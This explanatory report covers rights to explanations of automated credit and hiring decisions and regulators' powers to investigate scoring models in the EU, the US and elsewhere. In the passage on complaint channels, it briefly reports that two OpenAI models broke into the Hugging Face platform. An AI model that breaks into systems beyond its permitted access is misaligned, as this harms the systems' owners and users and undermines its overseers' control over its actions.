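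The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ruled largely against SCHUFA. The Federal Court set aside the parts of its judgments that went against the company and sent all four cases back for a new hearing. SCHUFA celebrated the outcome in a press release.

The written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, if the score really decided whether a company would deal with the claimant. The types of data include past defaults, recent credit applications and the length of someone's credit history. SCHUFA cannot refuse just by calling its method a business secret.

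This is a considerable change from 2014, when the same court, applying an older German law, protected SCHUFA's formula, its weightings and the way it formed comparison groups (Blasek, 2025, conference slides). The new rulings do not entitle anyone to the complete formula. SCHUFA can still ask for the case-by-case weighing that the CJEU described if it objects to disclosing a particular detail.

The Federal Court also made the score's influence easier to prove. According to Rijo, it named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much from consumers. Under the new rule, as Hubrig describes it, if SCHUFA sent a score to a company and the company refused the contract shortly afterwards, a court presumes that the score was the cause. The claimant does not need the company's internal records. SCHUFA could still try to rebut the presumption by showing that the company refused for another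 reason, such as a forged payslip.

The German presumption would not necessarily have helped the Austrian claimant, because it links a score to a refusal and the lower court in his case had found only that his score was requested. A person who asks for an explanation therefore needs evidence of both a transmitted score and a refusal, and the dates matter. The bureau's list of transmitted scores can prove the transmission, and a letter or email can prove the refusal. SCHUFA's lists in these cases went back only twelve months, which is a good reason to ask soon after a refusal.

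A claimant should ask about the score that SCHUFA sent to the particular bank on the particular day, not the "base score" that SCHUFA shows only to the consumer. Banks never receive the base score, so they cannot rely on it, and according to Rijo the Federal Court questioned whether the right to an explanation covers it at all.

Hubrig welcomes the presumption but criticises the requirement of actual harm. Someone who wants to understand her score before she looks for a flat has to wait until a landlord rejects her. Hubrig argues that this turns a right that should let citizens control how companies use their data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The GDPR's wording partly supports this view, because it requires meaningful information "at least" for automated decisions under Article 22, which leaves room for explanations in other cases. But the CJEU describes the right's main purpose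 as helping people comment on and contest a decision, which fits the stricter reading better. People can still ask for a copy of the data a bureau holds about them, even if they haven't been refused anything.

SCHUFA began replacing the disputed scoring model in spring 2026 with one that uses twelve published criteria, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November. Hubrig argues that the rulings will outlast the old model because they interpret the GDPR, which also applies to the new model.

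### What to ask for

A request for "the algorithm" is likely to fail. The CJEU has said that companies need not disclose the full algorithm, and the German claimants now have to rewrite two parts of their requests that the Federal Court found too vague. The applicant should instead name the decision, its date and the loan she applied for, and ask the lender for:

1. the personal data it used about her and where it got them;
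2. every score it received from another company, with the company's name and the date;
3. whether a person reviewed the result and could have departed from it;
4. which facts counted in her case, how the lender rated each one, and how it combined them;
5. what the result would have been with different data, including without the missed payment.

The first item relies on her general right of access, so the lender must give her the data even if it denies having made an automated decision. From the answer to the second, she can learn whether to write to a bureau as well. If the score came from a bureau, she should send it the fourth and fifth questions and enclose the refusal, because the bureau may not know that the lender turned her down. The third is useful if the lender disputes that the decision was "solely" automated. The lender's answer does not settle that question, but it commits the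 lender to an account that she can later compare with its records.

The GDPR gives a controller one month to respond and lets it extend that by two months if a request is complex. The applicant should keep the refusal letter and any emails about the application, since she may need them to show how soon the refusal followed the score.

### After a refusal

The applicant's best response depends on the reason given for the refusal. If the lender says that a person made the decision, she can rely on the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies even if the processing was only partly automated. If a bureau denies that its score was decisive, she can point to the dates and, in Germany, to the presumption. If either company claims a trade secret, she can ask it to submit the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, as the CJEU requires. If the answer is vague, she can quote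 the CJEU's standard and ask which of her data the company used and what would have changed the result.

When that does not work, she can complain to the supervisory authority or sue. A complaint is free, and the authority can demand all the information it needs for its task, including material the company will not show her. A court can award compensation if a breach of the GDPR caused her damage. Both routes are slow. CK had a final judgment in 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled in 2025. The Austrian claimant of 2026 had waited five years, and then the ruling in his favour was overturned.

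Someone who needs a loan this month should start by checking the lender's records about her. If those records list as missed a payment she can prove she made on time, she can demand a correction under Article 16 of the GDPR without waiting for an explanation of the model.

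## Requesting an explanation in the United States and elsewhere

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. If the refused applicant lives there, she relies on two federal laws from the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires the lender to give its reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires the lender to name any company whose report on her contributed to the refusal, and she can then inspect and dispute that company's file. Both laws apply whether a model or a person turned her down, so she doesn't have to prove that the decision was "solely" automated, as she might have to in Europe.

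### The lender's reasons

The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify her of its decision. It can state its reasons in that notice or tell her that she may ask for them, in which case she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the reasons to be specific. The lender must give the "principal reason(s)" and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2023). It cannot say only that she missed a qualifying score or did not meet its internal policies.

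The official commentary on Regulation B gives lenders a lot of freedom within that standard. It sets no number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant's was too short. Lenders that use a scoring system may also pick the principal reasons in more than one way. For example, they can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the passing mark, or with the average for all applicants.

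Suppose the invented lender, moved to the United States and working in dollars, had these averages:

| Factor | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Her shortfall | Average, all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 | 45 | 15 |
| Debt ratio | −42 | −48 | none | −30 | 12 |
| Years at address | 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −6 | 9 | −6 | 9 |

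The first method ranks the missed payment as the main reason, followed by income and length of residence. It doesn't count her debt ratio as a reason, because her ratio is better than that of people who barely passed. The second method ranks income and debt ratio highest. If the lender lists only two reasons, a notice based on the second method omits the missed payment, even though she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed it. She could object that the commentary forbids leaving out any principal reason, but it does not define the cutoff for principal reasons.

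Neither notice has to include the weights, the passing mark of 40 or the change that would have reversed the result. She would learn which facts to check, but not how close she came to passing.

### The file behind the decision

Her rights over the record of the missed payment depend on where the lender got it. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) makes the same point about rental history, which some lenders now use to assess applicants.

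If the record came from a consumer reporting agency, such as a credit bureau, the lender must name the agency and explain her rights to see and dispute the report. If the lender relied on a credit score, it must also disclose her score, the key factors behind it and the range of possible scores. She then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report, according to Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice*. The agency must disclose the sources of its information.

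If she disputes the missed payment, the agency must reinvestigate free of charge within 30 days, or 45 if she sends further relevant information during that time. The agency has five business days from receiving the dispute to pass it on to the company that reported the missed payment. It must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or cannot verify, which helps someone who has no proof of her own. It must send her the result within five business days of finishing the reinvestigation.

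She has fewer rights if the record came from elsewhere. If the lender called her former landlord, she has 60 days after learning of the refusal to ask in writing what kind of information the landlord gave. If the missed payment comes from the lender's own books, there may be no agency file to request, and she has to take it up with the lender.

Even a successful dispute corrects only her credit file. Neither ECOA nor the FCRA requires the lender to reopen her application, so she would have to apply again or ask the lender to reconsider.

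### What federal guidance remains

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, once issued guidance on how these duties apply to AI. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it told lenders that a model's complexity was no excuse for failing to give specific reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not just tick the nearest reason on its sample form if the listed reasons did not match the real ones.

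The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page records. The same day, it also withdrew guidance on access to consumer files, dispute investigations and the use of algorithmic scores in hiring.

The withdrawals changed less for applicants than it might seem, because the rules that the circulars interpreted are still in force. Under an appendix to Regulation B, a lender does not comply by ticking the closest reason on the sample form if the real reason is not listed. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns adverse action notices. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be discriminatory because of its results alone. Its removal matters more to groups than to one person asking for reasons.

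One trade column, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), reports that a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 makes lenders responsible for explaining their algorithms. The column may have confused this with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, which has a very similar number and content. An applicant should cite Regulation B, which supports her whether or not the new circular exists.

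Bank supervisors have added little for loan applicants. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examining their use of AI. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the framework ignores the risk of models refusing creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) already guarantees a statement of reasons, so the audits would be the larger change because they could show whether the stated reasons are true.

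### Are AI hiring scores consumer reports?

A rejected job applicant has no equivalent of ECOA's statement of reasons. If the score an employer used were a "consumer report", the FCRA would have required the employer to get her written permission before obtaining it and to give her a copy before rejecting her, while she could still point out mistakes.

A lawsuit against the hiring software company Eightfold tests this idea. Microsoft and PayPal use its software, according to Fortune (2026). Two job applicants sued on 20 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026). They allege that Eightfold secretly rated applicants' "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labelled people "team player" or "introvert" before any human read their applications.

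Eightfold disputes the claims. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that in April the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it sells software that employers use internally to analyse information applicants have provided. The FCRA defines a consumer reporting agency as a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold's defence is plausible if it only processes what applicants send to an employer, but much weaker if it adds material it collected elsewhere. Built In reports that, by Eightfold's own account, its data include material from career sites, job boards and LinkedIn. A court would still need to know whether those data go into individual applicants' profiles or were only used to help train the model.

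The CFPB's hiring guidance would have helped the plaintiffs, but it was withdrawn, so they have to argue from the statute. Eightfold's motion was still pending in late April 2026, so anyone who wants to use the same argument should first check the docket (No. 3:26-cv-1768, Northern District of California).

Applicants who won a case under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) would not get a statement of reasons, and might not get their score on request. The FCRA lets consumer reporting agencies leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the files they disclose, and a rating of likely success at work looks a lot like a predictor. The copy of the report that employers must provide before rejecting an applicant could therefore be more useful than the general right to see the file.

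### California and Colorado from January 2027

Two states have rules that go further than federal law, but both sets take effect on 1 January 2027, so they will not help someone refused in December 2026.

California's regulations, issued under the state's general privacy law, cover a system only if it makes a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Most small businesses are also outside the rules.

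Where the rules apply, they offer more than a federal notice does. A person can ask what the system is for, how it processed her information, what output it produced and how the company used that output. The company must also either let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to someone who can overturn it. Exceptions to this requirement include some hiring and admissions tools.

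A loan applicant may get little of this. The regulations cover lending decisions, but California's privacy law exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. That exemption covers most of what a bank learns from a loan application. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers data that California's rules exclude.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaced a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect. It applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A loan officer who weighs a score against other evidence is therefore using a covered system. The law also covers hiring, housing, education, health care, insurance and public benefits, although many insurers and health-care organisations comply through other rules.

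Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. It must also explain how the person can find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The statute does not require a list of the factors that counted against the person. Lenders give those factors in their ECOA notices, and they can combine the two notices if the result satisfies both laws.

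Colorado's main addition is a way to have the decision reconsidered. The applicant can have inaccurate data corrected, though not "opinions, predictions, scores". She can also ask for review by a trained person who looks at the primary evidence, does not default to the system's output and can override it. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, which is more than the statute entitles her to. The reviewer could approve the loan if her bank statement disproved the missed payment.

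The company owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), Colorado has adopted rules that set out when companies can decline a review and extend the law to decisions about existing loans. A company can withhold trade secrets if it tells her it has done so. The statute has no counterpart to the EU procedure for disputed trade secrets.

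She cannot sue under the new law either, because only the attorney general can enforce it, and the legislature budgeted for 0.4 of a full-time post to do so. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the attorney general's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. This suggests that one botched notice to an applicant in early 2027 is unlikely to attract attention. Crenshaw objects that the promise does not bind the attorney general and asks for a delay of at least a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI might also delay the law.

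### The United Kingdom, South Korea and Brazil

All three countries give people rights over automated decisions in general, but they differ on whether a human must review the case.

| Country | Who may ask | What they receive | Must a human review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Anyone subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and about the logic on an access request | Yes, if the person asks |
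| South Korea | Anyone whose rights or duties a fully automated decision significantly affects; a separate law covers credit assessments | An explanation; for credit, the result, the main criteria and the underlying data | Not usually for a loan |
| Brazil | Anyone whose interests a solely automated decision affects, including credit profiling | The criteria and procedures used, subject to trade secrets | No |

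The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Companies can now automate significant decisions without relying on a contract, a law or consent, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The wording on access to the logic behind a decision remains close to the EU's. British courts may consider the EU court's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet but are not bound by them, because they came after the UK left the EU's legal system.

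In South Korea, Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act lets people refuse a fully automated decision or demand an explanation of it. After a valid refusal, the company must set the decision aside or have a person redo it. But people cannot refuse a decision based on their consent or a contract, which covers most loans. The country's credit information law is more useful to refused loan applicants. It lets them ask whether the lender assessed them automatically and by what main criteria, submit information in their favour, and request a correction and a new calculation. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds a general principle that affected people should be able to get a meaningful explanation where this is technically and reasonably possible.

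Brazil's data protection law originally required that a natural person review automated decisions on request. A 2019 amendment removed that requirement, and the president vetoed Congress's attempt to restore it. Article 20 still entitles people to a review, but a company can use another automated process to do it. If the company withholds its criteria as a trade secret, the national data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

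An automated review would be enough for the refused applicant if the missed payment was recorded in error, since the rule would approve her on the corrected data. If she objects to losing 15 points for one missed payment, an automated review would not help, because the same rule would return 29 every time.

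## How regulators obtain records, models and explanations

The refused applicant can ask the lender why she scored 29, but she has few ways to check its answer. A regulator can order the lender to hand over the rule and the records behind it, and can sometimes run the rule. Its powers depend on the law it enforces. In the European Union, data protection authorities can already investigate a credit score, while the AI Act's powers over high-risk systems will have little practical use before 2 December 2027.

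The AI Act gives several powers to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products comply with EU law. It gives others to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

| Power | Who holds it | What it covers | Usable in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 58 | Supervisory authorities | Information, personal data, premises and equipment | Yes |
| AI Act Article 74 | Market surveillance authorities | Documentation and data sets of high-risk systems; source code under two conditions | Not in practice before December 2027 |
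| AI Act Article 77 | Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights | Documents that the AI Act requires | Yes, but few such documents exist yet |
| AI Act Article 75a | AI Office | Records, premises, explanations and access to the systems it supervises | Yes, for rules already in force |
| AI Act Articles 91 and 92 | Commission | Documentation of general-purpose models, and the models themselves | Yes |
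| Digital Services Act Articles 67 to 72 | Commission | Records, premises and algorithms of very large platforms | Yes |

Article 74 does not yet apply, for the same reason as Article 86. Even after December 2027, the exemption for older systems could keep a scoring model from 2025 outside Article 74's scope. Meanwhile, market surveillance authorities can use their general powers under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's law on product checks, to enforce the parts of the AI Act already in force, such as its ban on certain practices.

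### From a complaint to the first request

The applicant can start a GDPR investigation by complaining to the supervisory authority, as a group of Uber drivers did, or the authority can open one on its own initiative. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach to open a formal investigation, but it can request information earlier.

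Regulators may hear of a problem late if nobody complains. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, objected that the EU learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission now has separate complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on someone else's model, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

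Once it has a case, a data protection authority can use Article 58 to order the lender to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks, without first proving a breach. If the lender refuses access, the authority can fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A good first request to the invented lender would cover the scoring rule and its weights, the version in use on the day of the refusal, the applicant's stored details, the source of the missed payment, and any record that a person reviewed the result. The authority should also ask for other applicants' inputs and scores. It can obtain these and the scoring rule, although the applicant has no general right to them.

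Under the July 2026 amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office can make two kinds of request. A company may decline a "simple request", but risks a fine if it replies with false or misleading information. The company must answer a request made by formal decision, though it can challenge the decision at the Court of Justice. The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and documents. Article 58 does not list such an order among a data protection authority's powers, so the authority should ask for copies early.

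### Reading the documents

From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to give market surveillance authorities full access to their documentation and to their training, validation and testing data. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, this can include remote access, and the authority may ask only for what its task requires. Training data can be particularly useful in a discrimination case. If a lender trained its model on loan officers' past decisions, for example, the authority can check whether those officers treated similar applicants differently.

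Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must show that it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks possible using the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. No authority can satisfy the first condition yet, because those requirements have been postponed.

Article 74 does not mention a model's weights. This makes no difference for the invented rule, because its code would contain the 15-point deduction. But a neural network's code may only describe how to train and run it, while the numbers that determine its decisions are in a separate file. A market surveillance authority would have to use its general powers to get that file. Article 58 of the GDPR covers "all information" a data protection authority needs, without special conditions for code. The ordinary meaning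 of that phrase includes code and weights, so the GDPR may give a regulator more access than the AI Act.

The lender may also have more than one supervisor. When a regulated bank uses a high-risk system to provide financial services, its financial supervisor normally enforces the AI Act, although a member state can choose another authority. The data protection authority still enforces the GDPR. If the score came from a credit bureau that EU financial law does not regulate, a third authority could be responsible for the bureau's system.

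An equality body that suspects discrimination can use Article 77 to see documents companies keep under the AI Act. Since July 2026 it has had to request them through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The equality body can still use any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

### Questioning staff and inspecting premises

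A lender's files may show that a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by 15 points, but not who chose that number or whether loan officers ever overrule the score, so an investigator has to ask the staff. If the lender claims that a person reviews every refusal, the investigator can ask the reviewers what they look at and compare their answers with the logs.

AI Office officials can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. They can also ask staff to explain facts or documents, and record their answers. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary.

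These powers would not help with the hypothetical lender. The AI Office supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms, and systems built on a general-purpose model that the same provider or another company in its group developed. If an employer uses a recruitment assistant that a model developer built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer.

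A data protection authority can enter the lender's premises and access its data-processing equipment, subject to procedural law. Article 58 does not specifically mention interviews, so national rules determine whether an employee has to answer questions in person.

### Testing the system or a copy

The GDPR lets the authority carry out data protection audits, and its access to equipment gives it a basis for running tests. It could enter the applicant's details without the missed payment and see whether the score rises from 29 to 44. It could then run many applications to compare how the rule treats different groups.

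If the lender supplies a copy of the system, the authority should first check it by entering old applications whose scores are on record. If the copy returns 29 for this applicant and the recorded scores for several hundred others, it probably uses the rule that made the decision. If the scores differ, the lender may have changed the rule since the decision. Testing a copy does not disrupt the lender's business, but the copy may omit other parts of the process, such as a filter that rejects people before the model scores them.

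Market surveillance authorities can also obtain a product sample under a false identity and reverse-engineer it, and the AI Act lets them do this remotely. When documents are not enough to establish whether a high-risk system has breached fundamental rights, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to provide access and explanations.

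### Findings, orders and fines

Before the AI Office decides that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and describe the measures it is considering. The company can see the case file, subject to limits that protect confidential information. It can also offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of continuing the case. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) concerns separate procedural rules the Commission has drafted for these cases.

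The AI Office can order a company to comply, fine it and add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover until it cooperates. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments, including the company's name. Other affected people can then cite these decisions, although confidential details may be missing.

The supervisory authority's orders help the refused applicant more than a fine does. The authority can order the lender to answer her request for an explanation, correct her data, or change or stop its data processing. Article 58 does not let the authority order the lender to approve her loan.

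### General-purpose models and large platforms

If a company builds a hiring or lending tool on someone else's general-purpose model, the model's developer may hold some of the evidence. The Commission supervises these models centrally. It normally starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the foundation of the enforcement system.

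Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

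*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific about access than Article 74. The European Commission can ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare for them.

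The Commission may appoint outside experts after considering their ties to the provider, including any contracts in at least the previous 12 months. Providers have at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

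These evaluations concern the provider's duties and the model's risks. They could establish that a model tends to produce false reasons, but would not normally investigate why an employer rejected one candidate. If a national authority examining that employer's high-risk system cannot obtain information about the underlying model despite every appropriate effort, it can ask the AI Office under Article 75(3), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days.

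The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over platforms and search engines it has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can demand information, interview people who consent, and inspect premises. During an inspection, it can require the company to explain its algorithms and data handling. It can also order the company to give access to databases and algorithms or to keep documents, and can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

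The Commission used several of these powers on the social network X in January 2025. It requested internal documents about X's recommendation system, ordered the company to preserve records of changes to its algorithms until the end of that year, and asked for access to some of its technical interfaces.

An AI system that is part of such a platform now comes under both laws. According to the preamble to the July 2026 amendments, the Commission is expected to start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. The preamble also says that officials need the company's agreement to use information from an investigation under one law to enforce the other, so they may have to request the same records twice.

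### Bank examiners and civil investigators in the United States

US bank supervisors can examine a lending model without first receiving a complaint. Federal examiners regularly visit banks, read their files and question their staff. A bank's own tests of its model are an obvious place to start. In April 2026 the three main federal bank supervisors changed what they expect banks' files to contain.

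The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends that banks keep an inventory of their models, document how each one works, and have independent experts challenge it. It also recommends that banks compare each model's predictions with actual outcomes and keep monitoring the model after release. An examiner who receives these records can check whether the bank knew about a weakness and how it responded.

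The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so the hypothetical lender's formula might not count as a "model" if somebody made up the weights.

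In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models and said it would request information about banks' use of AI. The examination framework it issued in November may fill some of the gap. Examiners still have the power to ask for records, but banks now have less reason to create records that only the guidance recommends.

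Civil enforcement agencies can investigate the many lenders that are not banks by issuing a civil investigative demand, an order to provide documents, written answers or sworn testimony before any lawsuit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can issue one if it has reason to believe someone holds information relevant to a violation. The demand must identify the conduct under investigation and the law that applies. The recipient has 20 days to ask the bureau to change or withdraw it. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the bureau has to ask a federal court to enforce it. The bureau can require written reports as well as existing documents, so it can make a lender write an explanation of its model.

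State attorneys general often have similar powers. Massachusetts used its consumer protection and fair lending laws against the student lender Earnest Operations. Since 2014, Earnest had used algorithms in a three-stage process that rejected some applicants early through "knockout rules" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The state has not announced which investigative powers it used.

According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), Earnest's model for one product used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The office alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. It also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and had automatically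 rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

Earnest also allegedly sent inaccurate adverse action notices, which kept applicants from understanding their own creditworthiness. An applicant who had only the notice could hardly have discovered that it was wrong.

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, drop the variable and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI, and report regularly to the Attorney General. The case ended with an "assurance of discontinuance", which DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) describes as a substitute for a court order, so the allegations are not court findings. The ABA Banking Journal nevertheless reports that the state "sued". FBT Gibbons' *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents the case as an example of states acting while federal enforcement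 shrinks. State law has mattered more since July 2026, when the federal bureau removed the effects test from its credit rules.

### Staff, skills and missing records

EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their AI Act authorities. According to the Future of Life Institute, by 17 June 2026 nine had named both a market surveillance authority and the body that oversees product certifiers, twelve had made partial progress, and six had named neither. An April 2026 version of the Commission's list gave a national contact point for only eight of the 27 countries, and three of those were awaiting final approval.

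All 27 EU countries had named bodies to protect fundamental rights, but these bodies now depend on market surveillance authorities to obtain documents under Article 77 of the AI Act. In June, Austria had 19 such bodies but no market surveillance authority from which they could request documents.

People may have nowhere to complain even after a country formally designates its authorities. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine because a law in force since August 2025 names its authorities. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. The law is better evidence than the news report of who is responsible, but a complainant should check that the authority accepts cases.

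Staffing is also a problem at EU level. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers over general-purpose models began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Act requires national authorities to have adequate resources (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 70 AI Act*), and the July amendments provide for the same at the AI Office, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). It can hire outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules for AI systems. The experts add skills, but officials must still choose the cases and judge the experts' work.

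Regulators cannot obtain records that a company never made, and a retention order cannot recover records it has already deleted. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months, but these duties have been postponed. Until they apply, a lender might keep the score of 29 but not the version of the rule that produced it.

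US lenders have had a record-keeping duty for longer. Regulation B generally requires them to keep a consumer's application and the information they used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the consumer their decision or, if they know they are under investigation, until the investigation ends. If a computer made the decision, the lender needs to keep only the information entered into it. An investigator could therefore have every input and still be unable to reproduce the score without the old model.

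A lender that bought its model from a vendor may be unable to explain a refusal, even if the lender's own records are complete. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects banks to understand the model's design and test its results. Examiners can inspect some services that vendors perform for banks. In the EU, Article 58 lets a data protection authority demand information from a vendor that processes applicants' data for the lender. If the vendor only sold software that runs on the lender's own computers, it may be neither a controller nor a processor, and the authority may have to get the answers through the lender. Lenders should therefore secure a right to those answers when they buy the model.

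## How independent auditors and researchers get access

Unlike a supervisory authority, an independent auditor or university researcher cannot order the invented lender to hand over its scoring rule. Some outsiders get access because a law requires the company to hire an auditor, and others because the company invites them. EU law also lets researchers demand data from the largest online platforms. Everyone else has to test the system without permission. Invited auditors tend to see the most, but the company chooses them and may not invite them again. Uninvited testers see only outputs and risk being sued by the company, though they can publish what they like.

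### Audits required by law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens candidates for jobs and promotions. An independent auditor must test the software for bias within the year before an employer uses it, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. For each sex and ethnic group, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the tool advances 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool. Rejected candidates also can't learn from the summary why the tool rejected them.

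The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or the vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so outsiders cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

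The city did little to check for violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection department. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Three-quarters of the reviewers' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

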